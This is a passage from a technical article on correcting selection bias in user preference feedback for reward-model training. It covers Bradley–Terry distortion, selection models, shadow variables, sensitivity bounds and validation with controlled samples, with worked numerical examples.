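| Stabilised doubly robust | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.695 |

The plain doubly robust loss did worse than no correction on two of the three datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its average absolute error fell from 0.289 to 0.187, but R² also fell. This means most predictions improved but some were badly wrong, as one would expect if a few extreme labels had a large influence. The stabilised loss beat no correction on all three datasets, so controlling the weights seems to matter at least as much as adding an outcome model.

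This was a hard test for the method because whether a simulated user gave feedback depended on whether the user liked the response, which breaks the assumption behind both the weights and the outcome model. Each reward model was also trained on ratings of single responses from one dataset, so the results provide little evidence about comparisons pooled from several sources when the data records how they were selected.

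## When users choose whether to give feedback

The corrections so far share an assumption. Among comparisons with the same recorded context, a user who prefers answer A must be as likely to give a verdict as a user who prefers answer B. In the earlier notation, with $L$ for the verdict, $z$ for everything else on record and $O=1$ for a labelled comparison, the assumption is

$$P(O=1\mid L,z)=P(O=1\mid z).$$

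Unrecorded verdicts are missing at random if, given the recorded data, the chance that a verdict is missing doesn't depend on the verdict itself. Otherwise, they are missing not at random. *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (2015) traces this distinction to Donald Rubin in 1976. The coding and chat example met the condition because labelling depended only on the prompt type.

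Voluntary feedback often fails the condition. For example, people with extreme opinions are more likely to write online reviews, and a user with a complaint has more reason to click thumbs-down than a satisfied user has to click thumbs-up. In a preference pool, the risk is greatest for sources such as SHP and Chatbot Arena, where people choose whether to vote.

### A shift in the reward gap

Suppose a share $p$ of users prefer A to B. Those who prefer A vote at a rate $r_A$, and those who prefer B vote at a rate $r_B$. Among the votes, the odds in favour of A are

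$$\frac{p\,r_A}{(1-p)\,r_B}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\rho,\qquad \rho=\frac{r_A}{r_B}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the observed log-odds are the true log-odds plus $\log\rho$. The Bradley–Terry model equates log-odds with the reward gap, so the learned gap is also off by $\log\rho$. The table shows the effect when 60% of users prefer A.

| $\rho$ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
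| Share of votes for A | 33% | 43% | 60% | 75% | 82% |
| Error in the reward gap | −1.10 | −0.69 | 0 | +0.69 | +1.10 |

If people who prefer B are twice as likely to vote, the reward model ranks the less popular answer first. Filtering out weak preferences also skews the sample. In the earlier example with 100 people, the filter kept 50 of the 70 who preferred the first answer and 10 of the 30 who preferred the second, so $\rho$ is about 2.1.

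A reward model can absorb this error without any sign of a poor fit. Suppose users who prefer response $y$ vote at a rate proportional to $e^{s(x,y)}$, where $s$ might be high for jokes and low for dry but correct answers. The observed log-odds are then

$$\big[r(x,y)+s(x,y)\big]-\big[r(x,y')+s(x,y')\big],$$

and Bradley–Terry training recovers $r+s$ instead of $r$. Held-out votes will not expose the error, since they share the same selection.

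### Why the votes cannot reveal $\rho$

Suppose a chatbot shows answers A and B to 1,000 users, of whom 120 vote for A, 80 vote for B and 800 do nothing. These counts give two equations, $p\,r_A=0.12$ and $(1-p)\,r_B=0.08$, in three unknowns, $p$, $r_A$ and $r_B$. Each row below fits the counts exactly.

| True preference for A | Voting rate if A preferred | Voting rate if B preferred | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
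| 36% | 33.3% | 12.5% | 2.67 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 75% | 16% | 32% | 0.5 |

The true figure could be anywhere from 12%, if all the silent users prefer B, to 92%, if they all prefer A. With a million users, we would know the two products more precisely, but we still wouldn't know $p$. Recording more about each user helps only if the extra information explains why some users vote. Otherwise, the same problem recurs within every group.

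Doubly robust estimation does not help either. As in the jargon example, an outcome model fitted to the biased verdicts leaves the weighting step no average error to correct, so the estimate stays at 60% whatever the true value is.

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, measured this failure in simulated consumer surveys. Their doubly robust estimator combines human answers with a language model's predictions for everyone invited. When responding depended only on recorded facts, the estimator's average error was at most 0.03 if either model was right. When responding depended on the answer itself, the error was about 0.23 whether or not either model was right. The 95% confidence intervals then almost never contained the true value, and they missed it in all 1,000 runs where both models were labelled correct. "Correct" here can only mean that a model handles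 the recorded variables properly, since neither model can use answers that nobody gave. The language model's uncorrected predictions happened to be accurate on average in this simulation, so correcting them with self-selected human answers made the estimate worse.

The same pattern appeared in a test that hid some real survey answers. Estimates of how warmly Americans felt towards each political party, on a 100-point scale, were off by less than 0.03 points when the hiding depended only on recorded facts, but by 5.3 and 5.7 points when it depended on the answers themselves.

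### Simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to recover the share of all responses that satisfied the user by drawing on prior knowledge about how users behave. They took 20,000 UltraFeedback responses and treated a user as satisfied if GPT-4 had given the response at least 7 out of 10. An algorithm sorted the prompts into 18 topics. In each topic, satisfied simulated users clicked thumbs-up at a rate drawn from between 2% and 12%, and dissatisfied ones clicked thumbs-down at up to ten times that rate.

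| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *True quality* | *62.5%* | |
| Raw average of the thumbs | 26.2% | |
| Propensity weighting by topic | 37.9% | |
| Basic Bayesian model: satisfaction doesn't affect clicking | 36.4% | 33–40% |
| Same two click rates for every topic | 84.7% | 83–86% |
| Separate click rates by topic, vague priors | 30.0% | 14–53% |
| Separate click rates by topic, informative priors | 54.8% | 38–72% |

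Propensity weighting solved only part of the problem, by correcting for some topics attracting more feedback than others. The most successful model also used two informative priors, which are assumptions about plausible values that the data can still override. One assumed that satisfied users click around 7% of the time, and the other that dissatisfied users click about 2.5 times as often. When Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times, this model's intervals contained the true value every time, while the basic model's never did. The informed intervals reflect the uncertainty, but they were typically 40 percentage points wide, compared with 6 for the basic model, which is too wide to tell a good chatbot from a mediocre one.

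Comparing how well the basic and informed models fit the feedback is little help in choosing between them. They predicted held-out click counts almost equally well, but one's estimate of true quality was off by 26 points and the other's by 8.

The informed model's success depends heavily on its priors. Its prior for how often satisfied users click thumbs-up is centred on 7%, which is also the mean of the simulator's range. Users gave a thumbs-up on about 4.4% of interactions, and dividing that by 7% gives 62%, almost exactly the true quality, without any model. Dividing by 10%, which is still well within the prior's range, gives 44%.

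Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that companies set the priors from their own click counts, assuming that about half of users are satisfied. If 5% of interactions get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, the rule gives a click rate of 10% for satisfied users and 20% for dissatisfied ones. Those rates imply a quality of 50%, the figure the company assumed. The priors are wide enough to tolerate some error, and they argue that true quality between 30% and 70% would be close enough. But they cite a real deployment with an estimated quality of 83%. At that level, the same click counts would mean that dissatisfied users click about ten times as often as satisfied ones, not twice as often.

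The priors can also make the estimates worse when there is no bias to correct. The table shows each method's error, in percentage points, for different maximum ratios between the click rates of dissatisfied and satisfied users.

| Maximum ratio | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 2.5 | 18.0 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
| Propensity weighting | 0.2 | 11.8 | 24.6 | 31.2 |
| Informative priors | 12.5 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 12.9 |

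When the ratio is 1, satisfaction has no effect on clicking, and propensity weighting is nearly exact. The informed model is off by 12.5 points because its priors are set for a bias that isn't there.

The analysis also dropped the 49% of interactions that the sorting algorithm could not assign to a topic. A company that did the same would learn about its common topics but not about unusual requests, where quality may differ.

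The study estimates average quality, and the bias it simulates would matter much less for training a reward model. Within each topic, dissatisfied users click $\kappa$ times as often as satisfied users, where $\kappa$ is fixed whichever response they saw. This lowers the log-odds of a thumbs-up by $\log\kappa$ for every response to a given prompt, so a reward model trained on this feedback would still learn the right gaps between responses to the same prompt. The bias harms a reward model when the factor varies with the response, as in the example of jokes, and the study did not simulate that case.

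### Learning preference and participation together

Wang and colleagues did train reward models in their study of simulated copying. Besides the weighted and doubly robust losses described earlier, they tested a method of their own called ImplicitRM. It uses two small networks. One predicts the chance $q$ that a user likes a response, and the other predicts the chance $t$ that a user who likes it will copy it. A copied response counts as liked. For a response that nobody copied, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

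$$\frac{q(1-t)}{1-qt}.$$

Training uses these probabilities as labels for the first network, updates the second in a similar way, and repeats. ImplicitRM explained 52% of the variation in UltraFeedback's true labels, compared with 36% for the stabilised doubly robust loss and 15% with no correction. It also did best on HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF.

The data still determine only the product $qt$. If users copy a certain kind of answer 20% of the time, it might be that 40% like it and half of those copy it, or that 80% like it and a quarter of those copy it. Swapping the two networks would leave the fit unchanged. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are right, but the copying data cannot confirm that they are. The simulator also used each response's true label to set its chance of being copied, so copying may have tracked preference more closely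 than it does among real users, who seldom copy casual chat even when they enjoy it.

### Selection models

Recovering $p$ requires information from outside the votes. Economists often use a selection model that James Heckman published in 1979, which treats voting and preferring as linked decisions. Each user has an unobserved inclination to vote and an unobserved leaning towards A or B, and votes if the inclination exceeds a threshold. The model assumes that the inclination and the leaning follow a bivariate normal distribution, a two-variable bell curve. Their correlation measures how strongly voting depends on which response the user prefers.

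In the example with 1,000 users, this assumption is not enough, because the votes supply only two numbers and the model has three unknowns: the threshold, the average leaning and the correlation. The model also needs an instrument, a variable that affects whether people vote but not what they prefer. The visibility of the feedback buttons can serve as one, although it only adds noise to a propensity model.

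Suppose the chatbot shows a pop-up asking for a vote to another 1,000 users, chosen at random.

| | No pop-up | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Votes | 200 | 500 |
| Votes for A | 120 (60%) | 245 (49%) |

Users who vote only after seeing the pop-up like A less than those who vote without it, which suggests that users who still don't vote like A even less. Fitting the normal model to these counts gives an estimate that about 36% of all users prefer A.

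The pop-up provides good evidence that whether users vote depends on their verdict. The 36% estimate, however, assumes that a bell curve describes the 500 users who ignored the pop-up. Without that assumption, the counts are consistent with anything from 25% to 75%. The estimate also requires that the pop-up not change users' preferences, which it might do if it annoys them.

### Shadow variables

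A shadow variable works in the opposite way to an instrument. It must be recorded for everyone, predict the verdict, and be independent of whether the user votes once we know the verdict and the recorded context. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) gives an example from a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Some teachers' assessments were missing, but the parents' reports could serve as a shadow variable because they should be strongly correlated with the teachers' assessments.

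For preference data, the shadow variable could be a language model's judgment of each pair, whether or not the user voted. Suppose the model's choices for the original 1,000 users are as follows.

| | Voted for A | Voted for B | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 120 | 80 | 800 |
| Judge chose A | 96 (80%) | 24 (30%) | 360 (45%) |

If the judge's choices are independent of voting once we know the verdict, it also chooses A for 80% of the silent users who prefer A and 30% of those who prefer B. Let $u$ be the share of silent users who prefer A. Then

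$$0.8\,u+0.3\,(1-u)=0.45,$$

so $u$ is 30%. That makes 240 silent users who prefer A, and with the 120 who voted for it the total is 360, or 36%. It follows that $\rho$ is 2.67.

The judge doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its errors follow the same pattern among voters and non-voters. *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) notes that a two-valued shadow variable is sufficient when there are only two possible verdicts, so a judge that just picks A or B can be enough.

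However, a judge that barely tracks users' preferences is of little use. In the example, the judge's two rates are 50 points apart, so an error of 1 point in the 45% figure changes $u$ by 2 points. If the rates were 5 points apart, the same error would change it by 20 points. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) finds that the answer remains identifiable in theory while the data's information about it shrinks to zero.

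The independence assumption is harder to defend. Suppose long answers discourage people from voting, and the judge tends to choose long answers. Its choices would then be related to voting even among users with the same preference. If it chose A for 40% of the silent users who prefer B, instead of 30%, the true preference for A would be 22%, but the calculation would still give 36%. Including length in the recorded context would address this problem, but not similar problems caused by features that nobody thought to record.

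*The price of a weak shadow variable* also reanalyses a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and finds no usable shadow variable in either. The paper's explanation is that whoever decided which outcomes to observe had already used the same characteristics to predict the same outcome. A pool that developers filtered with a reward model may have a similar problem, because another model's score for the same texts is unlikely to be independent of the filter.

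### AI judgements as weak shadow variables

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) relaxes the requirement that the shadow variable be informative enough to determine a single average rating. It keeps the independence assumption and computes the interval of average ratings consistent with the data. The interval narrows to a single value when the AI's measurements distinguish all the possible ratings well enough. For instance, a yes-or-no measurement generally can't determine the response rates for five different star ratings, but it can rule out many combinations of them.

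They tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. They used language models playing different customers to simulate whether each would have left a rating, and separately prompted language models to assess the conversations. Using these assessments cut the average width of the interval by 89%, from 2.05 points to 0.23. The interval's midpoint was off by 0.06 points on average, less than for any of the methods that give a single estimate.

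One of those methods was Heckman's, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues used the AI assessments as its predictors, and they had designed those assessments to predict ratings and not participation, which is the reverse of what an instrument should do.

Prompting the language model to answer as a particular customer could improve its rating predictions, but it also brought in traits that affect whether that customer responds. Neutral questions, such as whether the conversation resolved the issue, came closer to satisfying the independence assumption. With every prompt, the chance of responding varied by less than 4.5 percentage points among conversations with the same true rating.

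This is encouraging, but language models simulated the decision to respond. Real customers may stay silent for reasons the models do not reproduce, and their silence could be related to the AI's assessment in ways the test would miss.

### Asking the silent users

The most direct remedy is to get verdicts from some of the people who did not volunteer them. In the running example, the company could choose 100 of the 800 silent users at random and pay them to answer. If 30 prefer A, the estimate for all users is

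$$0.2\times 60\%+0.8\times 30\%=36\%,$$

with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. This requires no bell curve and no assumption about a judge's errors. It does require that the choice be random, that nearly everyone chosen replies, and that payment or delay doesn't change their verdicts.

If only half of the 100 reply, the problem returns on a smaller scale. If 15 of those 50 prefer A, the overall figure could be anywhere from 24% to 64%, before allowing for sampling error. A high response rate in the follow-up therefore matters more than a large number of invitations.

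When a company can't reach the original users, it can pay other people to judge a random sample of the unrated comparisons. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend collecting a small set of these judgments to check their estimates. The judgments don't depend on which users chose to vote, but they reflect the preferences of the paid raters, who may care about different things than the users do.

All of these methods, like rating propensities, need a record of the comparisons that users saw but did not judge, which a merged pool lacks. Tigre and Souto apply a correction only if there is a full list of the people invited, and otherwise advise collecting better data.

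## Sensitivity analysis for unrecorded causes of selection

A company that can't reach its silent users and has no instrument or shadow variable can't learn the true reward gap from votes alone. It can still work out how strong the unrecorded selection would have to be to reverse a ranking. If only an implausibly strong effect would reverse it, the ranking is fairly safe. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) traces this approach, called sensitivity analysis, to Cornfield and colleagues' 1959 discussion of the evidence on smoking and lung cancer.

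Suppose 60% of the recorded verdicts favour answer A, so the recorded odds are 1.5. The true odds are the recorded odds divided by $\rho$, the ratio of the voting rate of A's supporters to that of B's supporters. If $\rho$ could be anywhere between 1/2 and 2, the true odds are between 0.75 and 3, and the true share who prefer A is between 43% and 75%. The ranking reverses once $\rho$ passes 1.5. The recorded reward gap of 0.41 could be wrong by up to $\log 2$, or 0.69, in either direction, so the true gap is between −0.29 and 1.10.

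For any pair, the value of $\rho$ that would turn the recorded lead into a tie equals the recorded odds:

| Recorded share for A | 55% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reward gap | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| $\rho$ that implies a tie | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 9 |

Chance variation makes a ranking more fragile. With 200 votes, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure starts at about 53%, and at that lower bound a $\rho$ of 1.14 is enough for a tie. With 20,000 votes, the required $\rho$ is 1.46. More votes bring it closer to 1.5 but never above it.

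### Two ways to limit selection

Statisticians usually state the limit in terms of odds. Let $z$ be the recorded facts about a comparison and $u$ the unrecorded ones, which may include the verdict itself. Write $e(z,u)$ for the chance that the comparison gets a label. The Rosenbaum model, named after the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, limits how much the odds of a label can differ between any two comparisons with the same recorded facts:

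$$\frac1\Gamma\le\frac{e(z,u)\,/\,(1-e(z,u))}{e(z,u')\,/\,(1-e(z,u'))}\le\Gamma.$$

The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, instead measures each comparison against the ordinary propensity $e(z)$, the average for comparisons with the same recorded facts:

$$\frac1\Gamma\le\frac{e(z,u)\,/\,(1-e(z,u))}{e(z)\,/\,(1-e(z))}\le\Gamma.$$

In both the marginal and Rosenbaum models, $\Gamma=1$ means no unrecorded selection. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) points out that larger values mean different things in the two models. A limit of 2 in the marginal model allows one comparison to have twice the average odds of selection and another to have half. Their odds then differ by a factor of 4, which a limit of 2 in the Rosenbaum model would rule out.

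*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) applies the marginal model to a yes-or-no outcome that is recorded only for some cases, with the outcome itself in place of $u$. This version suits missing verdicts. In the earlier chatbot example, 120 of the 1,000 users voted for A, 80 voted for B and 800 did not vote. If the 1,000 users were evenly split between A and B, 24% of A's supporters and 16% of B's must have voted. That is a $\rho$ of 1.5, a Rosenbaum $\Gamma$ of 1.66, or a marginal $\Gamma$ of 1.31, so an analyst who reports such a figure needs to say which scale it uses.

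### Worst-case weights

A fifth of the chatbot's users voted, so ordinary propensity weighting gives each vote a weight of 5. In general, if the ordinary weight is $W=1/e(z)$, the odds of staying silent are $W-1$. The marginal model lets these odds shrink or grow by a factor of $\Gamma$, so the correct weight is between

$$1+\frac{W-1}{\Gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+\Gamma\,(W-1).$$

With $\Gamma=2$, the odds of 4 could range from 2 to 8, and the weight from 3 to 9.

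To find the highest possible preference for A, we give A's votes large weights and B's votes small ones, keeping the total at 1,000, the number of users. Each vote counts for at least 3 users, so B's 80 votes represent at least 240. That leaves at most 760 for A, or 76%. By the same reasoning, A's 120 votes represent at least 360 users, so the lowest possible figure is 36%. If we ignored the total and counted every A vote as 9 users and every B vote as 3, A would get 82%, but the weights would add up to 1,320.

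| $\Gamma$ | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest preference for A | 60% | 54% | 44% | 36% | 28% | 12% |
| Highest preference for A | 60% | 65% | 71% | 76% | 81% | 92% |

With no limit on $\Gamma$, the interval's width depends only on the share of missing data. For ratings from 1 to $M$, Chen and colleagues give the width as $M-1$ times the missing share. For a yes-or-no verdict, it equals the missing share, which is 80 percentage points here. A high response rate therefore helps at every value of $\Gamma$. If 800 of the 1,000 users had voted, with the same 60% for A, a $\Gamma$ of 2 would give an interval of 54% to 64%, and A would still lead.

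### Choosing treatments when records are incomplete

Kallus and Zhou used worst-case weights to learn treatment policies from medical records, where doctors may have acted on facts missing from the records. A policy is a rule that assigns treatments based on recorded characteristics. The method compares each candidate policy with a baseline policy, such as treating nobody. It finds the permitted weights that make each candidate look worst relative to the baseline, then picks the candidate with the best worst case.

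To find those weights, the algorithm sorts patients by how strongly their outcomes count against the candidate policy. Patients below a cut-off get their lowest permitted weight and those above it get their highest, so the algorithm only has to search for the most damaging cut-off. Training alternates between this search and small changes to the policy.

If $\Gamma$ is large enough to cover the real confounding and the baseline is one of the candidates, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error. The baseline's difference from itself is always zero, so another policy is chosen only if it improves on the baseline even in the worst case.

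Kallus and Zhou tested the method on data from the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone therapy after menopause. Its observational study had suggested that the therapy cut heart disease by 40–50%, but hormone treatment in the randomised trial ended early because heart disease rose. Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial bonus for treatment, which they varied.

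With a moderate bonus, the ordinary methods did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method did better for some values of $\Gamma$. With a large bonus, treatment benefited nearly everyone, and the robust method was too conservative and did worse than ordinary weighting. The guarantee protects patients from harm relative to the baseline, but they can still miss out on a benefit.

### Sharper bounds

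Kallus and Zhou's estimator divides by the total weight without requiring that total to match the number of patients. In the chatbot example, this would give an interval of 33% to 82% instead of 36% to 76%. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, call the bound loose and the resulting policies overly conservative. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, makes a similar criticism of bounds that pick each weight separately, and tightens them by requiring the weights to have the right average.

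*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search for weights with a formula. To get the highest possible average, the formula gives the top $1/(1+\Gamma)$ of outcomes the upper weight and the rest the lower one. With $\Gamma=2$, a third of the chatbot's votes count 9 and the others count 3, which averages to the required 5. The top third are all votes for A, and the result is again 76%. If characteristics are recorded, the formula applies separately to each combination of them. The method also corrects for errors in the estimated propensities and outcomes, much as doubly robust estimation does, which gives it the lowest possible variance in large samples.

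They compared the methods on simulated patients. The table shows how much each learned policy improved on assigning treatments at random.

| True $\Gamma$ | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighting | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary doubly robust | 1.30 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Kallus and Zhou | 1.21 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Hess and colleagues | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

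Protecting against confounding slightly worsened results when $\Gamma$ was 2 and improved them when it was 4 or more. Both robust methods used the true $\Gamma$, which a real analyst would not know. In a separate test where the true $\Gamma$ was 7, the new method still beat ordinary doubly robust estimation with $\Gamma$ set to 100. Kallus and Zhou's method reverted to its baseline as the assumed $\Gamma$ grew.

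Hess and colleagues used a randomised trial of stroke treatments. To create confounding, they deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. With $\Gamma$ set to 24, their method produced the best policy of those compared. That value is much larger than the confounding they had introduced, which changed the odds of receiving aspirin by a factor of only about 3 if the four treatment groups were equal in size. The best-performing $\Gamma$ is therefore a poor guide to how much confounding there is.

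A robust policy can treat more people than an ordinary one. In data on Head Start, a US preschool programme, Jin and colleagues found that an ordinary method would enrol no children, while their robust method gave priority to children with lower family incomes and less educated mothers.

### A procedure for reward models

No published study appears to have applied the Rosenbaum or marginal model to language-model preference data. Chen and colleagues' work on customer-service ratings comes closest. The procedure below is built from the methods above and has not been tested experimentally.

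1. Set an upper limit on $\rho$ for each source or group of comparisons, and use its inverse as the lower limit. Paid raters who judged every pair they received might get a limit of 1, and Reddit voters a limit of 3.
2. Train an ordinary reward model and compute the reward gap for each pair of interest.
3. Extend each gap by the logarithm of the limit in both directions. The ranking survives if the resulting interval excludes zero.
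4. Repeat with several limits and list the rankings that survive each one.

Suppose the reward model scores answer A 1.2 points above B, and B 0.3 points above C.

| Limit on $\rho$ | Rankings that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | A above B, B above C |
| 2 | A above B, A above C |
| 4 | A above C |
| 5 | None |

At a limit of 2, the developer can no longer tell whether B is better than C but can still pick A as the best answer. Pairs whose ranking becomes uncertain at a low limit are good candidates for new verdicts.

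A developer could also build the uncertainty into training. If the true preference rate for a pair is somewhere between $p_-$ and $p_+$, and the reward model predicts $q$, a robust loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}(q)=\max_{p\,\in\,[p_-,\,p_+]}\big[-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)\big].$$

The prediction that minimises this loss is the rate closest to 50% within the interval. Training shrinks each reward gap by the logarithm of the limit, or to zero if the gap is smaller than that. With a limit of 2, a recorded preference of 80% becomes 67%, and one of 60% becomes a tie.

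Most pairs have only one verdict, so the interval has to be computed from the rate an outcome model predicts. Copying Kallus and Zhou's search instead would give the largest weights to the comparisons with the highest losses. Many of those are misclicks, so the reward model would learn most from mistakes. Hess and colleagues' estimator cannot be applied directly either, because their theorem assumes continuous outcomes and a verdict has only two values.

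When rewards are tied, the language model stays close to where it started. As with the hormone policies, this is safe only if that starting point is acceptable.

### Choosing the limit

An analyst can use recorded factors as a benchmark by removing one from the propensity model, measuring how much the odds change, and asking whether an unrecorded factor could matter as much. In the hormone data, Kallus and Zhou found that leaving out most variables changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, with age among the exceptions. They also suggest training policies at several values of $\Gamma$ and checking each policy's worst case at the other values. A policy trained with a $\Gamma$ of 1.14 stayed safe up to 1.2 and lost little if the confounding was weaker.

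In the earlier coding and chat example, users labelled 40% of the coding pairs and 10% of the chat pairs, or 25% overall. The odds of a label are 0.67 for coding, 0.11 for chat and 0.33 overall. If the data didn't record the prompt type, the marginal $\Gamma$ would have to be at least 3 to cover its effect. With $\Gamma = 3$, A's raw win rate of 72% gives an interval of 36% to 86%. The interval contains the true win rate of 60%, but it is wide because the model allows for an unrecorded factor that predicts the verdict perfectly. Prompt type is a much weaker predictor, since users prefer A in 80% of coding pairs and 40% of chat pairs.

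This benchmark works poorly if the recorded factors are few or unimportant. If a pool keeps only texts and source names, analysts can't use it to measure how much a user's annoyance affects voting, and annoyance may matter more than any recorded factor.

An experiment can provide a better benchmark. Jin and colleagues studied a job-training programme that had randomised eligibility. They used the randomisation to bound the programme's effect, then chose the smallest $\Gamma$ at which the sensitivity model's lower bound was no higher than the experimental one. In the earlier pop-up example, half the users voted when asked, so the true preference for A lay between 24.5% and 74.5%. The same rule gives a marginal $\Gamma$ of about 3.8. This choice is cautious because the experimental bounds allow for every user who still did not vote to prefer B.

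Rambachan and colleagues also directly limit the difference in outcomes between recorded and unrecorded cases, which some people may find easier to think about than odds. In the chatbot example, A keeps its lead as long as more than 47.5% of the silent users prefer it, which is 12.5 points below the share among voters. A product team may have a view on whether a difference that large is plausible.

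### When the bounds are too wide

Few conclusions may hold under a credible limit on $\rho$. If $\rho$ could be as high as 10, a ranking holds only when at least 91% of the recorded verdicts agree. The limits for successive stages of selection also multiply. If voting, filtering and merging could each favour the same verdict by a factor of 1.5, the overall $\rho$ could reach 3.4.

Bruns-Smith finds that, over repeated decisions, bounds become too conservative for practical use when an unrecorded factor persists, as a patient's socio-economic status does between hospital visits. The bounds are much less sensitive to a factor that varies independently from one decision to the next. In a long conversation with a chatbot, an unrecorded factor such as the user's level of patience is likely to persist.

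Morandi and Viswanathan's model with vague priors gives a wide interval, which they defend as an "honest report" that the feedback isn't enough to tell a good system from a bad one. Setting an arbitrary limit would give a narrow interval that is more convenient but less informative. There are two better ways to narrow the interval.

One way to narrow the interval is to limit the average effect of selection as well as its maximum. Kallus and Zhou propose this for cases where unrecorded factors affect only some people, and *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* replaces the worst-case limit with an average one. In the chatbot example, if $\Gamma$ is 2 but the weights differ from 5 by no more than 1 on average, the interval shrinks from 36–76% to 50–70%. The analyst has to justify the limit on the average too, and the votes provide no evidence for it.

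The other approach is to add information. Chen and colleagues use AI assessments and, as in the marginal model, limit the factor by which the odds of staying silent can vary with the assessment among people with the same true rating. The earlier example with an AI judge gave a 36% preference for A, assuming no such variation. If the odds of silence could differ by a factor of up to 1.25 from the average for users with the same preference, the true figure would be between 25% and 45%. B would still lead at any factor up to 1.4.

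## Testing and guiding corrections with a controlled sample

Corrections rely on assumptions that a developer can't check using the pool, such as an assumed limit on unrecorded selection. To find out whether a correction worked, the developer needs some verdicts that did not pass through the pool's filters.

Comparisons held out from the same pool can't provide this test, because they went through the same selection. On the pair in the earlier jargon example, a correctly adjusted model's held-out accuracy is 20 percentage points lower than a biased model's. If a correction reverses the model's preference on one pair in ten, and all of those pairs are like that one, overall held-out accuracy falls by 2 percentage points because the correction worked.

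Judgments from the target population would show the improvement. If 64% of that population prefers the plain answer on the reversed pairs, which make up 10% of the test set, the corrected model's overall accuracy rises by nearly 3 percentage points. When two reward models rank a share $d$ of $n$ test pairs differently, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is at most $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d$ at 10%, 1,000 independent test comparisons give a standard error of about 1 point, which is small enough to detect the gain.

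### The best source depends on the test

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public preference datasets and mixtures, and another on all of them combined. They scored each model on seven benchmarks. The table shows three of these and the average of all seven. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. Of the other two, one uses real human preferences and the other uses answers that are objectively right or wrong.

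| Training data | RewardBench | Human preference | Correctness | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Preference | 88.1 | 62.8 | 60.6 | 67.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 85.0 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| UltraInteract | 81.3 | 60.0 | 64.4 | 63.5 |
| Arena-100k | 74.5 | 69.4 | 60.3 | 61.7 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness and red-team data | 51.3 | 41.9 | 49.2 | 44.8 |
| Everything combined | 79.5 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

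Infinity-Preference scored 13.6 points higher than Arena-100k on RewardBench but 6.6 points lower on human preferences, so which dataset is better depends on what the reward model is for. UltraInteract, whose preference labels come from reference solutions, scored highest on correctness. The combined model scored 3.9 points lower than Arena-100k on human preferences, and one existing mixture had a higher overall average than the combined model, at 69.4.

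Arena-100k has an advantage on the human-preference test because that test also consists of votes from Chatbot Arena. Its score of 69.4 may therefore overstate how well the model would predict the preferences of people outside Chatbot Arena.

### Another model as the judge

A second reward model is a cheap substitute for new human verdicts. Some of the mismatches that Djuhera and colleagues found with such a model matter little. In HelpSteer, for example, the model's scores for the two responses were often nearly equal. A code-only dataset had fewer mismatches than the others, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to spot.

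The judge was not fully independent of the data, because its training mixture included UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, two of the five datasets it audited. Reward models also tend to share biases. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites work on five reward models that found biases related to length, position, flattery and the writing style of particular models.

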